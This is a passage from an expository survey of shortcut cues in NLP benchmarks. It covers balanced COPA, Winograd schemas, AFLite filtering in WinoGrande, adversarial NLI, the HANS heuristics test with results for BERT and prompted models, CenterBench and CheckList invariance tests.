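The dataset had similar but weaker cues. The word "a" had a productivity of 57.5% and a coverage of 21%. "The" had a productivity of 39%, which is also useful to a model because the alternative containing it is more often wrong than right. RoBERTa scored about 60% when trained on the alternatives alone.

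Kavumba and colleagues had five people write new premises, because negating the original ones would not have made the wrong alternative right. For example, a new premise saying that the woman trembled makes nervousness the more plausible cause. In a sample of 100 items from the balanced set, the majority answer of three online workers was right 97% of the time, compared with 100% for the original items. The workers also disagreed somewhat more on the balanced set, so a few of the new items may be harder.

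Kavumba and colleagues added the 500 mirrored items to the training set and kept the original test set. They also split the test items into 190 easy ones, which RoBERTa had consistently answered correctly without the premise, and 310 hard ones. Both models in the table output only a choice.

| Model | Training set | All items | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Original | 76.5% | 83.9% | 71.9% |
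| BERT-large | Balanced | 74.5% | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | Original | 87.7% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | Balanced | 89.0% | 88.9% | 89.0% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the difference between easy and hard items almost disappeared. BERT had been using the cues, and when they stopped predicting the label in training, it learned something else that worked about as well. The balanced training set was twice as large, which probably helped. With a balanced set of the original size, RoBERTa scored 85.4% on the hard items, about the same as before.

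Niven and Kao changed the test items, while Kavumba and colleagues changed the training items, so the two experiments don't measure the same thing. Their results therefore don't establish that BERT understood causes but not arguments. Kavumba and colleagues suggest two other reasons for the contrast. COPA is easier, since simple word co-occurrence statistics already reach 71%, and BERT is known to be poor at noticing negation, which the mirrored arguments depend on.

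Mirroring also left another kind of cue in COPA. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, shuffled the words of each alternative and found that RoBERTa, given the premise, still picked the right one 78% of the time. They then used 8 to 100 examples to train a version of RoBERTa that answers by filling in a missing word. It scored 82–88% on the items that most models had solved in shuffled form but only 54–58% on the rest, where guessing gives 50%.

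A mirrored item can't cancel such a cue, because the premise changes along with the answer, and words in the new premise may be associated with words in the new answer. The size of the difference calls for some caution, though, because shuffled words still reveal which events an alternative describes, and a model that has learned that flu makes people cancel parties could use that knowledge. The items that models failed in shuffled form may also be harder.

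### Twin sentences

Balancing predates these studies. In 2010 Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, named after an example in Terry Winograd's doctoral thesis, as an alternative to the Turing test. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two that change what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase.

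*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains why the twins work. Any clue that doesn't depend on the changed word points to the same answer in both sentences, so it is wrong in one of them. A rule that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun has exactly a 50% chance of being right on a sentence drawn at random from a pair.

Pairing sentences as twins does not remove a cue in the changed word itself. Levesque's rules excluded a sentence in which a racing car passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racing car" and "fast" often occur together. But the standard collection still includes some sentences with this flaw. In one pair, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired in one version and removed in the other. People repair roofs more often than they repair trees, so a model could answer from this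 association alone. Other researchers later found 37 such sentences among the collection's 273, or 13.6%.

Good schemas were also hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour. Many promising sentences had no usable twin, or sounded unnatural with the changed word.

The best system in a 2016 competition scored 58% on 60 related pronoun problems. By November 2019, a fine-tuned RoBERTa had scored 90% on the Winograd sentences without writing out any reasoning. Kocijan and colleagues, who include Levesque's collaborators on the challenge, do not think this showed common sense. They say Douglas Hofstadter was right when he warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding.

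### Filtering items with a model

Writing a mirrored item takes skill, and for many tasks there is no obvious way to do it. Another approach is to collect many items and discard those that a weak model can solve. The builders don't need to know what the cues are, since the model detects them.

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, used this approach to make a much larger Winograd-style dataset. Online workers wrote about 38,000 pairs of twin sentences, and other workers checked them, which left 53,000 valid questions. The researchers then applied a filter called AFLite, which works as follows:

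1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 questions, then discard those questions.
2. Use this model to convert each of the remaining 47,000 questions into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
3. Train 64 simple linear classifiers to predict the answers from the embeddings, each on a different random sample of 10,000 questions.
4. Have each classifier answer the questions outside its sample, and calculate the share of correct predictions for each question.
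5. Remove the 500 questions with the highest shares, provided these are at least 75%.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until a round removes fewer than 500 questions.

Only 12,282 questions remained. Many of the discarded ones had a pattern that counting single words would not reveal. In one pair, a monkey loves playing with balls and ignores some blocks, and the model has to say which toys he found "exciting" in one version and "dull" in the other. A model can solve both by matching the positive word to the toys he loved and the negative word to those he ignored.

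The best model, a fine-tuned RoBERTa that output only a choice, scored 79.1% on the filtered test set, compared with 94.0% for people. AFLite sometimes removes one twin and keeps the other, so about a third of the surviving questions have no twin and lack the guaranteed label balance that made Winograd schemas attractive. Kocijan and colleagues also consider many of the questions flawed.

Models soon improved on the filtered datasets. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) describes an arms race in which builders filter with the best available model and developers then train a better one. The best score on HellaSwag, another filtered dataset, rose from 47% to 93% within a year or two, and on WinoGrande it rose from 79% to 90%. *WinoWhat* (2025), which supplies a paraphrased version of WinoGrande, lists later non-reasoning models that include Gemma 2 27B at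 83.7% and GPT-4, with a few solved examples in its prompt, at 87.5%.

### Writing items that fool a model

Builders can also use a model while people are writing the items. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected the dataset ANLI this way in *Adversarial NLI*. They gave online workers a passage and a target label and asked for a hypothesis that fitted the label but would fool a model. If the model gave the right label, the worker could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the item, and a third settled any disagreement. Only checked items that had fooled the model could go into the test sets.

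In the first round, the workers wrote hypotheses to fool a BERT model trained on SNLI and MNLI. In the second and third, they tried to fool groups of RoBERTa models that had also been trained on data from earlier rounds. The share of hypotheses that fooled the model and passed the checks fell from 18% in the first round to 8% in the second and 9% in the third.

The scores depend heavily on which model the workers were trying to fool. The first-round BERT model scores 0% on that round's test set because Nie and colleagues kept only items it got wrong. A RoBERTa model trained on the same two datasets scored 47.6% on these items. On the second round, written against RoBERTa, BERT scored 28.9% and the same RoBERTa model scored 25.4%, although RoBERTa was stronger on ordinary NLI items.

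None of these models wrote out reasoning, and on the second round both scored below the 33% expected from guessing. The workers had probably reversed some cues, as in the toy case, instead of just balancing them. But more recently, Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, got 77.9% of the intact ANLI items right in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's study of word deletion.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this dependence more systematically in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They adapted AFLite to filter the evaluation items of four datasets, using each of 18 fine-tuned models in turn as the filter, and then tested all 18 on each filtered set. The models all output only an answer.

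Stronger filters made the sets harder for every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on MNLI, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The models' ranking also changed with the filter, and models did especially badly when they shared a pre-trained base with it. Some of the changes in ranking are probably due to chance, since small differences can change the order when all the scores are between 35% and 45%.

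Filtering also disproportionately kept items whose labels people disagreed about. A model can fail an item because the item lacks a cue, the inference is hard, or the label is debatable, and the filter can't distinguish these cases. Benchmark builders can reduce the problem by filtering with several unrelated models and having people relabel the remaining items, but the result will still depend on the models they used.

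### A statistical test for balance

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, set out what a perfectly balanced dataset would look like. No single feature of an item, such as the presence of a word, would carry any information about the label:

p(label | feature) = 1 / (number of labels)

With two labels, the probability of each label given any single word should be 0.5. Gardner and colleagues call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. They argue that language understanding should count as one, because context can change the effect of any word. "Amazing" usually signals a favourable film review, but it can also appear after "not" or in a sarcastic remark. A model that relies on the word alone has learned how reviewers tend to write rather than how words combine.

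They then model how people's habits upset this balance. Suppose a writer thinks of items from a balanced source with two labels, positive and negative. Whenever an item contains a certain word and has the negative label, the writer rejects it with probability r and thinks of another. Half of the items with that word start out positive, and the writer keeps all of these. The other half are negative, and the writer keeps a fraction 1 − r. The positive share among the items that remain is therefore:

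p(positive | word) = 0.5 / [0.5 + 0.5(1 − r)] = 1 / (2 − r)

The share of positive items is 0.5 if the writer rejects nothing and 1 if the writer rejects every negative item. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the outcome resembles the biases found in real datasets, not that people write this way.

To decide whether a word's observed share p̂ differs from the balanced value p₀ by more than chance would allow, they use a standard z-test:

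z = (p̂ − p₀) / √[p₀(1 − p₀) / n]

Here n counts only the items that contain the word. If r = 0.2, the writer rejects one in five negative items with the word, and the expected positive share is 1/1.8, or 0.556. If 100 items contain the word and the observed share equals the expected one, z = 0.056/0.05, or about 1.1, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 such items, the denominator falls to 0.0158 and z rises to about 3.5, which would be very unlikely in a balanced dataset.

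Collecting more data from the same writers therefore doesn't remove the bias. The expected share stays at 0.556, and the cue becomes easier for a statistician to detect, and presumably for a model too.

A builder who tests thousands of words will get some high z values by chance, so they need a stricter threshold. Gardner and colleagues corrected for the 28,000 different words in SNLI, which raises the threshold to a z of about 5. To reach it, our example would need about 2,000 items containing the word.

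Even so, the z-test flagged far more cues than a ranking by pointwise mutual information would suggest. That ranking favours words like "nobody", which almost always appear with one label. The z-test also picks up frequent words that appear only slightly more often with one label. For example, "for" and "to" had the two highest z-scores for "neutral".

A statistically significant cue may still be of little use to a model. If a word appeared in 100,000 items and 51% of them were positive, z would be above 6, yet predicting "positive" whenever the word appeared would be right only 51% of the time. To see whether models had picked up the cues, Gardner and colleagues gave single words in place of full sentences to a small NLI classifier fine-tuned on SNLI. The probability of the associated label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words with high z-values than for words with low ones. The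 effect seems real, although one-word items are so unnatural that they may reveal little about how the model treats the same words in sentences.

The theory also offers some guidance on restoring balance by editing items. Under strong assumptions about which words people change, the edited items will be balanced if about half the edits change the label. In one set of yes/no questions, edits to items containing a typical word changed the label 43% of the time, and almost every word fell within the range expected by chance. In a set of film reviews, the edits always changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many cues as the originals.

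### How much to balance

If single words can be cues, so can combinations of words. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate the problem with four phrases and their sentiment:

| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words appears once with each label, so the set is balanced by Gardner and colleagues' definition. But a model can memorise that "very good" is positive without learning what "not" does, and then get "not very good" wrong. To rule this out, the builder would have to balance pairs of words as well.

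However, if every pair of words here were equally often positive and negative, a model would have nothing left to learn, because the sentiment depends on how the two words combine. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest item removes all the information about the labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that builders can remove the shortcuts by balancing and still keep the useful signal. Some statistical features of logic problems seem hard to balance for a similar reason.

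WinoGrande may be a practical example. Sakaguchi and colleagues found that RoBERTa scored about 75% on the filtered test set after training on some 10,000 questions from the whole collection, but no better than chance after training on the 9,248 filtered questions. The amount of data was similar, so the filter had evidently removed something RoBERTa needed to learn the task, or at least to do well on the test.

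Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that balancing removes some useful knowledge. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and an elephant is usually taller than a zebra. Texts leave so much unsaid that a reader without such defaults would understand very little, although a model that always follows them will make mistakes. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather have developers train models on more negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and let models decline to answer when the context isn't clear.

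These are good arguments against balancing everything in a training set, and Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that partial balancing can still help. The arguments are weaker for a diagnostic test set, which doesn't have to teach the model anything. A test on which elephants are taller than zebras only half the time would show whether the model recognizes when a text describes an exception, and it wouldn't make the model forget which animal is usually taller. The point about combinations still applies, since a test balanced for single words may leave a shortcut based on pairs of words.

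### Uninformative and irrelevant features

Gardner and colleagues treat every correlation between a single word and a label as equally suspect. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this conflates two properties. A feature is uninformative if knowing it doesn't help predict the label, and irrelevant if changing it wouldn't change the label.

A feature can be irrelevant to the correct label but still carry information about it. Suppose most restaurant reviews about pizza are positive and most about sushi are negative. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive label, but replacing it with "sushi" in "the pizza was amazing" doesn't make the review less favourable. This is a typical cue, and it is likely to fail on reviews by people with different tastes.

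A feature can also be uninformative by itself but still relevant. In the table of four phrases, "not" appears equally often with each label, so it doesn't predict the label alone. Yet changing "very good" to "not good" reverses the sentiment, so it would be a serious mistake for a model to ignore "not" because it is balanced.

Eisenstein recommends concentrating on features that predict the label but shouldn't affect it. Identifying them takes knowledge of the task, because frequencies in the data don't show how changing a word would affect the label. He also shows that even in a very simple artificial language, all the words are uninformative only if several probabilities have exactly the right values, so almost any natural dataset would fail Gardner and colleagues' test.

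Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, tested whether this distinction matters in practice. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large to output only labels, using NLI training data balanced for two features. The first feature, a pair of exclamation marks added to some hypotheses, is irrelevant to the label. A model trained only on items with the marks did about as well on items without them as on items with them.

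The second feature was word overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. Joshi and colleagues trained a model only on high-overlap items, with all three labels equally common. Overlap therefore did not predict the label in training, but the model still did badly on low-overlap items, especially entailments.

The model may not have learned a shortcut. Recognizing an entailment may only require knowing that "whole week" means "entire week" when overlap is high, but may require knowing that northern Canada is cold when overlap is low. Balancing the labels doesn't make these two inferences equally easy, and a model trained on one kind gets little practice at the other.

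The two kinds of feature therefore need different test items. If a feature is irrelevant, such as a director's name in a film review, the builder can change it and check that the answer stays the same. Word overlap and negation do affect the answer, so the builder must test whether a model treats them as sufficient on their own. This requires items that share the feature but have different labels. Those items must also differ in some other way, which creates new difficulties.

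## Writing items on which a named shortcut gives the wrong answer

The best-known test that targets a suspected shortcut is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. It tests whether a model treats word overlap as sufficient for entailment. Every word in a HANS hypothesis also appears in its premise, but the premise entails the hypothesis in only half of the items.

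### Three suspected rules

McCoy and colleagues suspected that NLI models rely on three rules of thumb. One is the lexical overlap rule, under which a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This rule gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", the rule still gives entailment, which is now wrong, because the premise contains the same words as before.

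Under the subsequence rule, a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced", which contains "the actor danced" but means that the doctor danced. Under the constituent rule, a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, such as a clause. So "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would wrongly entail "The artist slept". The rules are nested because every constituent is a subsequence, and every subsequence contains only words from the premise.

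A model is likely to learn such rules only if they work on its training data, so McCoy and colleagues counted the cases in MNLI's training set. Each row of the table includes the cases in the rows below it.

| Rule | Items where it is right | Items where it is wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

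Only about a third of all MNLI items are entailments, so full overlap is a strong cue for entailment. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise is negated. Even without that shortcut, a model that always follows the overlap rule where it applies gets fewer than one in a thousand of the 392,702 training items wrong because of it.

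### Templates and controls

McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each rule, five where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 items from each template, 30,000 in all. For example, one template for the subsequence rule is:

The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]. → The [noun 2] [verb].

Filling the slots gives the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran" and the hypothesis "The actor ran", which doesn't follow from it. To keep the rules apart, the researchers excluded subsequences and constituents of the premise from the hypotheses for the overlap rule, and constituents from those for the subsequence rule.

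Templates can easily produce nonsense, which could give the answer away. If the premise were "The student read the book" and the hypothesis were "The book read the student", a model could reject the hypothesis just because books don't read. McCoy and colleagues therefore used nouns such as "doctor", "lawyer" and "actor", because almost any of these people could plausibly do anything to any other.

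They also controlled for vocabulary that a model might not have learned. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model that had only seen "believed" followed by a person could hardly be expected to know this. So the researchers used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each relevant construction.

HANS has two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", because it is often unclear whether a failed inference is neutral or a contradiction. For example, "The actor was helped by the judge" suggests that the actor did not help the judge but doesn't rule it out, so "The actor helped the judge" could be labeled neutral or a contradiction. McCoy and colleagues counted both as "non-entailment".

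### What the first models did

The models tested were BERT and three older neural networks, all trained on MNLI and able to output only a label. One of the older networks ignored word order, one read the words in sequence, and one used a diagram of each sentence's grammar. All four were almost always right on items where the shortcut rules give the right answer, but most of their scores were below 10% on items where the rules give the wrong answer.

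BERT did somewhat better than the other models on the overlap items, but it scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". The table shows its accuracy on three pairs of templates with similar premises.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Follows? | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors were supported by the tourists | The tourists supported the authors | Yes | 100% |
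| The senators were helped by the managers | The senators helped the managers | No | 0% |
| The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors | The secretaries saw the actors | Yes | 77% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists | The presidents saw the tourists | No | 39% |
| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors | The banker ran | Yes | 100% |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor | The senators ran | No | 50% |

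BERT answered "non-entailment" for 39% of the conjunction items where the hypothesis did not follow, but also for 23% of those where it did. Part of the 39% therefore probably reflects a general tendency to answer "non-entailment" for such sentences. With passives, BERT did not distinguish at all between items where the hypothesis followed and items where it did not.

### Why a score below chance is informative

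BERT averaged about 98% on the 15 templates where the rules hold and 12% on the 15 where they fail. Its overall average was therefore about 55%, similar to what a model would get by guessing on every sentence, or by answering a few templates correctly and guessing on the rest.

Scoring the two labels separately rules out guessing. A model that guessed between two answers would score about 50% on each label. A model that guessed among MNLI's three labels would score 67% on the items where the shortcut rules fail, since both "neutral" and "contradiction" count as right there. To score 12% on those items, a model must systematically prefer the wrong answer, as it would if it followed the rules.

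However, a model that answered "entailment" to everything would produce the same pattern. BERT scored 84% on MNLI, so it doesn't do this in general, and something about the HANS items must trigger the answer. Overlap is the obvious candidate, but HANS sentences are also short and formulaic, and the test has no low-overlap items for comparison. McCoy and colleagues say only that the models' behavior was consistent with the rules, which seems about right.

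BERT's exact scores also need some caution, because *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) found that repeated training runs of one model can get widely different scores on HANS. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), which compares ways of reducing shortcut use, reports each model's lowest score across HANS's six combinations of rule and label, so that a good result on one rule doesn't hide a failure on another.

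### How people did

We would learn little about models from a test like this if people failed it in the same way. McCoy and colleagues gave part of HANS to online workers and excluded 105 who got simple control questions wrong. The other 95 averaged 76%, while workers from the same platform had scored 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. Three linguists who hadn't heard of the project averaged 97% on HANS.

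HANS is therefore harder than MNLI for people too. But the workers scored about the same on both labels, 75% where the hypothesis followed and 77% where it didn't, so unlike the models, they did not favour "entailment".

Particular sentences can mislead people. In an older experiment, some participants who had read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said that Jerry had played the violin. Several HANS templates use similar constructions, and a balanced average across all templates could hide such errors.

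### Training on similar items

McCoy and colleagues then retrained the models on MNLI plus 30,000 new items generated from the HANS templates, none of which appeared in the test. The models now did very well on HANS, except that the network that did not represent word order still failed where order mattered. BERT's MNLI accuracy hardly changed, going from 84.1% to 84.4%. So BERT was capable of handling these sentences, but MNLI alone had provided too little training signal for it to learn to do so.

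The models could have memorised which templates go with which label. To check, the researchers repeated the training five times, each time leaving out six of the 30 templates and testing the models on those.

BERT did well on some of these tests. It had never been trained on the two overlap templates that put a phrase like "behind the manager" after the subject, but it scored 100% on the one where the premise entails the hypothesis and 97% on the one where it doesn't. It also did well on sentences that begin with an adverb, which entail the hypothesis if the adverb is "certainly" but not if it is "probably".

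In other cases, BERT seems to have replaced one shortcut with another. It scored 0% on passives where the hypothesis follows from the premise, probably because the training set still included passives where it does not. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 100% on clauses introduced by words such as "unless", but fell from 100% to 3% on the matching template with words such as "because". BERT had apparently learned to reject both kinds of clause, whatever the introductory word meant, although the first result alone would look like a success.

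Training on HANS-like examples also helped BERT on a separate set of comparisons, such as whether "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" entails "the dog is not more nasty than the cat". BERT improved a lot on the short sentences but only modestly on the long ones. McCoy and colleagues suggest this is because most HANS sentences are short.

### Shortcut Suite and prompted models

Yuan and colleagues extended this approach to prompted language models in 2024. Their test, Shortcut Suite, takes 3,000 HANS items for each of the three rules. It adds three more sets made by altering MNLI items, each aimed at a different shortcut:

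- The negation set adds a phrase such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis.
- The position set adds phrases such as "red is red" five times at the start or end of one of the sentences.
- The style set rewrites the premise in the English of the Bible.

The table shows accuracy on the HANS items for four of the models. In each cell, the first number is for items where the rule holds and the second is for items where it fails. "Steps" means that the prompt included a request for written reasoning.

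| Model | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct | 86% | 97 / 100% | 96 / 74% | 97 / 80% |
| GPT-4, steps | 81% | 94 / 100% | 98 / 61% | 96 / 94% |
| Gemini-Pro, direct | 76% | 81 / 98% | 89 / 49% | 78 / 47% |
| Gemini-Pro, steps | 73% | 68 / 95% | 66 / 56% | 75 / 59% |
| Llama 3 70B, direct | 75% | 94 / 97% | 100 / 40% | 84 / 11% |
| Llama 3 70B, steps | 79% | 79 / 99% | 94 / 58% | 49 / 72% |
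| Llama 2 13B, direct | 54% | 99 / 42% | 100 / 6% | 96 / 1% |
| Llama 2 13B, steps | 56% | 60 / 75% | 53 / 57% | 54 / 42% |

GPT-4 got most of the overlap items right, which BERT had mostly gotten wrong, but it still made many mistakes on the subsequence items. When Llama 2 13B answered directly, it followed the subsequence and constituent rules about as closely as BERT had.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that written steps notably reduce shortcut use. GPT-4's results on the constituent items support this, since its accuracy rose from 80% to 94% when the rule failed and hardly changed when it held. But Llama 2 13B's gains when the rule failed came with large losses when it held. On the subsequence items, its accuracy rose from 6% to 57% when the rule failed and fell from 100% to 53% when it held. It had stopped following the rule, but its average rose by only two points and was still little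 better than guessing.

Adding solved examples to the prompt sometimes lowered accuracy. With three MNLI examples, GPT-3.5's accuracy on overlap items where the rule fails dropped from 84% to 39%. With examples from the shortcut sets instead, it rose to 90%. Three MNLI examples were apparently enough to encourage the shortcut, as fine-tuning on MNLI had done for BERT, while examples that contradicted the shortcut discouraged it. Neither kind of example helped on the constituent items, where GPT-3.5 scored 40% with no examples, 9% with MNLI examples and 35% with examples from the shortcut sets.

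This may help explain why examples improved HANS scores in other studies. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models that had only been pre-trained and that chose an answer without written reasoning. The models did poorly on HANS without examples and much better with a few drawn from HANS's own data. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reported the same trend in an earlier model with 530 billion parameters. Answering directly, that model scored 52% on HANS with no examples and 73% with the most examples tried, while the much smaller GPT-2 stayed near chance.

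Memorised test items are unlikely to explain such gains. Madaan and colleagues searched the training data of two Llama-style models they had trained and found almost no overlap with HANS.

The three other sets in Shortcut Suite also lowered accuracy. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 54% on the negation items when it answered directly. It also gave more "contradiction" answers, which suggests that it was using negation as a cue. The six phrases added to these items are supposed to be obviously true, so that the label stays the same, but a careful reader could reasonably decide that the premise does not support one of them, "and history never change".

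### HANS results since 2025

Fine-tuned models still do much worse on HANS items where the shortcut rules give the wrong answer. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI ten times, and it answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS items on average. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned two much larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 1,000 MNLI items. Answering with only a label, both scored 92–93% on a two-label version of MNLI and at least 99% on HANS items where the rules give the right answer. On items where the rules give the wrong answer, Llama scored 39% and Qwen 45%.

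These scores are far above BERT's but still below chance. Gao and colleagues also warned the models in every training prompt not to predict entailment merely because the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. When they tested the models without the warning, Llama's score had risen to 42% and Qwen's had fallen to 43%. A more elaborate method, which also penalised the models for giving the right label when advised to use the shortcut, raised the scores to 48% and 50%.

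In the study by Min and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI when prompted to answer only "yes" or "no". Adding a formal representation of each sentence's meaning to the prompt raised the HANS score to 87% but lowered the MNLI score to 75%. The researchers traced both changes to the model answering "no" more often. If a model says "yes" too readily, answering "no" more often can raise its HANS score even if it understands the sentences no better. This makes an overall HANS score hard to interpret, even when it rises.

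### A newer test of the same kind

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and there seem to be no HANS results for reasoning models. However, *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) applies the same approach to models that can reason before they answer. Its test, CenterBench, targets a different shortcut, which is to assume that a sentence describes whatever is most plausible.

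CenterBench uses sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed". More clauses make a sentence harder to follow, as in "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over". Each of the test's six levels of nesting has 30 plausible sentences and 30 implausible ones, such as one in which a mailman seats a waiter. A model that works out the grammar should do about equally well on both.

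The table shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results at the deepest level, with and without its reasoning mode. Easy questions are about who did what, medium ones are about linked clauses or the number of people or things mentioned, and hard ones are about chains of events.

| Questions | Direct, plausible | Direct, implausible | Reasoning, plausible | Reasoning, implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81% | 43% | 95% | 92% |
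| Medium | 56% | 57% | 84% | 71% |
| Hard | 18% | 16% | 59% | 61% |

On easy questions, reasoning reduced the gap between plausible and implausible sentences from 38 points to 3. With only one level of nesting, the gap was 4 points even without reasoning, so Claude seems to have relied on plausibility mainly when the grammar was difficult.

On medium questions, reasoning raised accuracy more on plausible sentences than on implausible ones for Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across the six levels, Claude scored 9 to 18 points higher on plausible sentences when it reasoned, but the difference was under five points when it answered directly. In one case, Gemini's written reasoning included the correct answer, that a teacher had read a mailman his rights, but Gemini rejected it and named no one.

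Implausibility may not account for the whole gap. The two sets match only in grammar, although Madhusudan and colleagues describe them as matched. The implausible sentences use different nouns and verbs, including awkward ones such as "trumpeted at" and "echolocated", which could make them harder for reasons other than implausibility. HANS avoided this problem by making all its sentences plausible.

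### Shortcuts that nobody has named

The main weakness of targeting is that it detects only shortcuts that somebody has thought of. A model with a perfect HANS score does not follow the three rules on these 30 templates, but it may follow other rules. For example, it might answer "non-entailment" whenever the hypothesis contains a word that is not in the premise. HANS would not detect this, because its hypotheses contain no such words.

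A check designed for one kind of cue can also miss another. Cues in the hypothesis did not explain how the models run through an online service performed on damaged MNLI items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suggest that word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis may have helped instead. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis can't detect this overlap.

Naming a shortcut also lets developers train against it, as in the experiments with HANS-like data. After such training, a high score is weak evidence that a model avoids shortcuts the test doesn't cover. When *Peel, Don't Whack* compares ways to reduce shortcut use, it marks a method that relies on handmade features for HANS's rules, because those features build in prior knowledge of what the test targets.

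*UNMASK* (2026) describes a system that searches for shortcuts automatically. It proposes possible cues, tests them statistically and then trains BERT to rely on them less. Ordinary BERT scored 10% on the HANS overlap items where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer. Training against single-word cues raised this to 40%. Training against the cues that UNMASK found raised it to 54% and lowered BERT's MNLI score by about one point.

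The system could find more because its candidates included relationships between the two sentences, such as the ratio of their lengths, which a list of suspicious words can't express. But 54% is still close to guessing, and the results varied greatly across the three training runs. An automatic search can also find only cues that the candidate features chosen by its designers can describe.

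## Editing items so that the answer should change, or should not

A builder who doesn't know which shortcut to suspect can change a small part of an existing item and see whether the model's answer changes. The edit can either change the correct answer (an answer-changing edit) or leave it the same (a meaning-preserving edit).

The two kinds of edit catch opposite errors. In the earlier example of the dogs in a field, changing the field to a living room should change the answer, so a model that still answers "entailment" has missed a relevant difference. Changing two dogs to three should leave the answer the same, so a model that changes its answer is responding to an irrelevant detail.

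A bad rule can pass either test alone. Suppose a task has two labels, and three imaginary models answer all the unedited items correctly.

| Model | Right after answer-changing edits | Right after meaning-preserving edits |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 0% | 100% |
| Changes its answer after any edit | 100% | 0% |
| Changes its answer only when the relevant part changes | 100% | 100% |

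The first row is plausible because a model that predicts the label from the hypothesis alone will behave this way whenever the builder edits only the premise. The second row is less so, and with three labels such a model would also have to pick the correct new label. But many models change some answers after irrelevant edits.

### Comparing pairs of answers

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted both ideas from software testing in a method called CheckList. An invariance test edits an item without changing its meaning, and the model passes if its answer stays the same. A directional expectation test makes an edit that should move the answer in a known direction. CheckList also includes small sets of simple items that each test one ability, much like HANS.

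One of their tasks was to decide whether two questions from Quora are duplicates. If both questions ask what India thinks of Donald Trump, replacing Trump with someone else in only one should change the answer to "not duplicates". Replacing the name in both should not change the answer. BERT failed 35% of the tests that changed names in one question and 12% of those that changed a name in both. RoBERTa failed 30% and 9%. Both models output only a label, and both scored about 91% on the ordinary test set. Both failed more often when the answer should have changed, as we would expect if they relied on the number of shared words.

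Commercial systems had similar problems. In late 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues swapped place names in tweets to airlines, such as San Jose for Denver, which shouldn't affect whether a tweet is favourable. Google's sentiment system failed 21% of these tests, Amazon's 15% and Microsoft's 7%.

Such tests are inexpensive because they need no labelled data. As *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) explains, CheckList's edited pairs test the relationship between two outputs, not whether either is correct. A model can therefore pass an invariance test by giving the same wrong answer twice. Some directional tests are also lenient. One adds "You are lame." to a tweet and fails the model only if its predicted sentiment becomes noticeably more positive, so a model that ignores the added sentence passes.

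### Contrast sets

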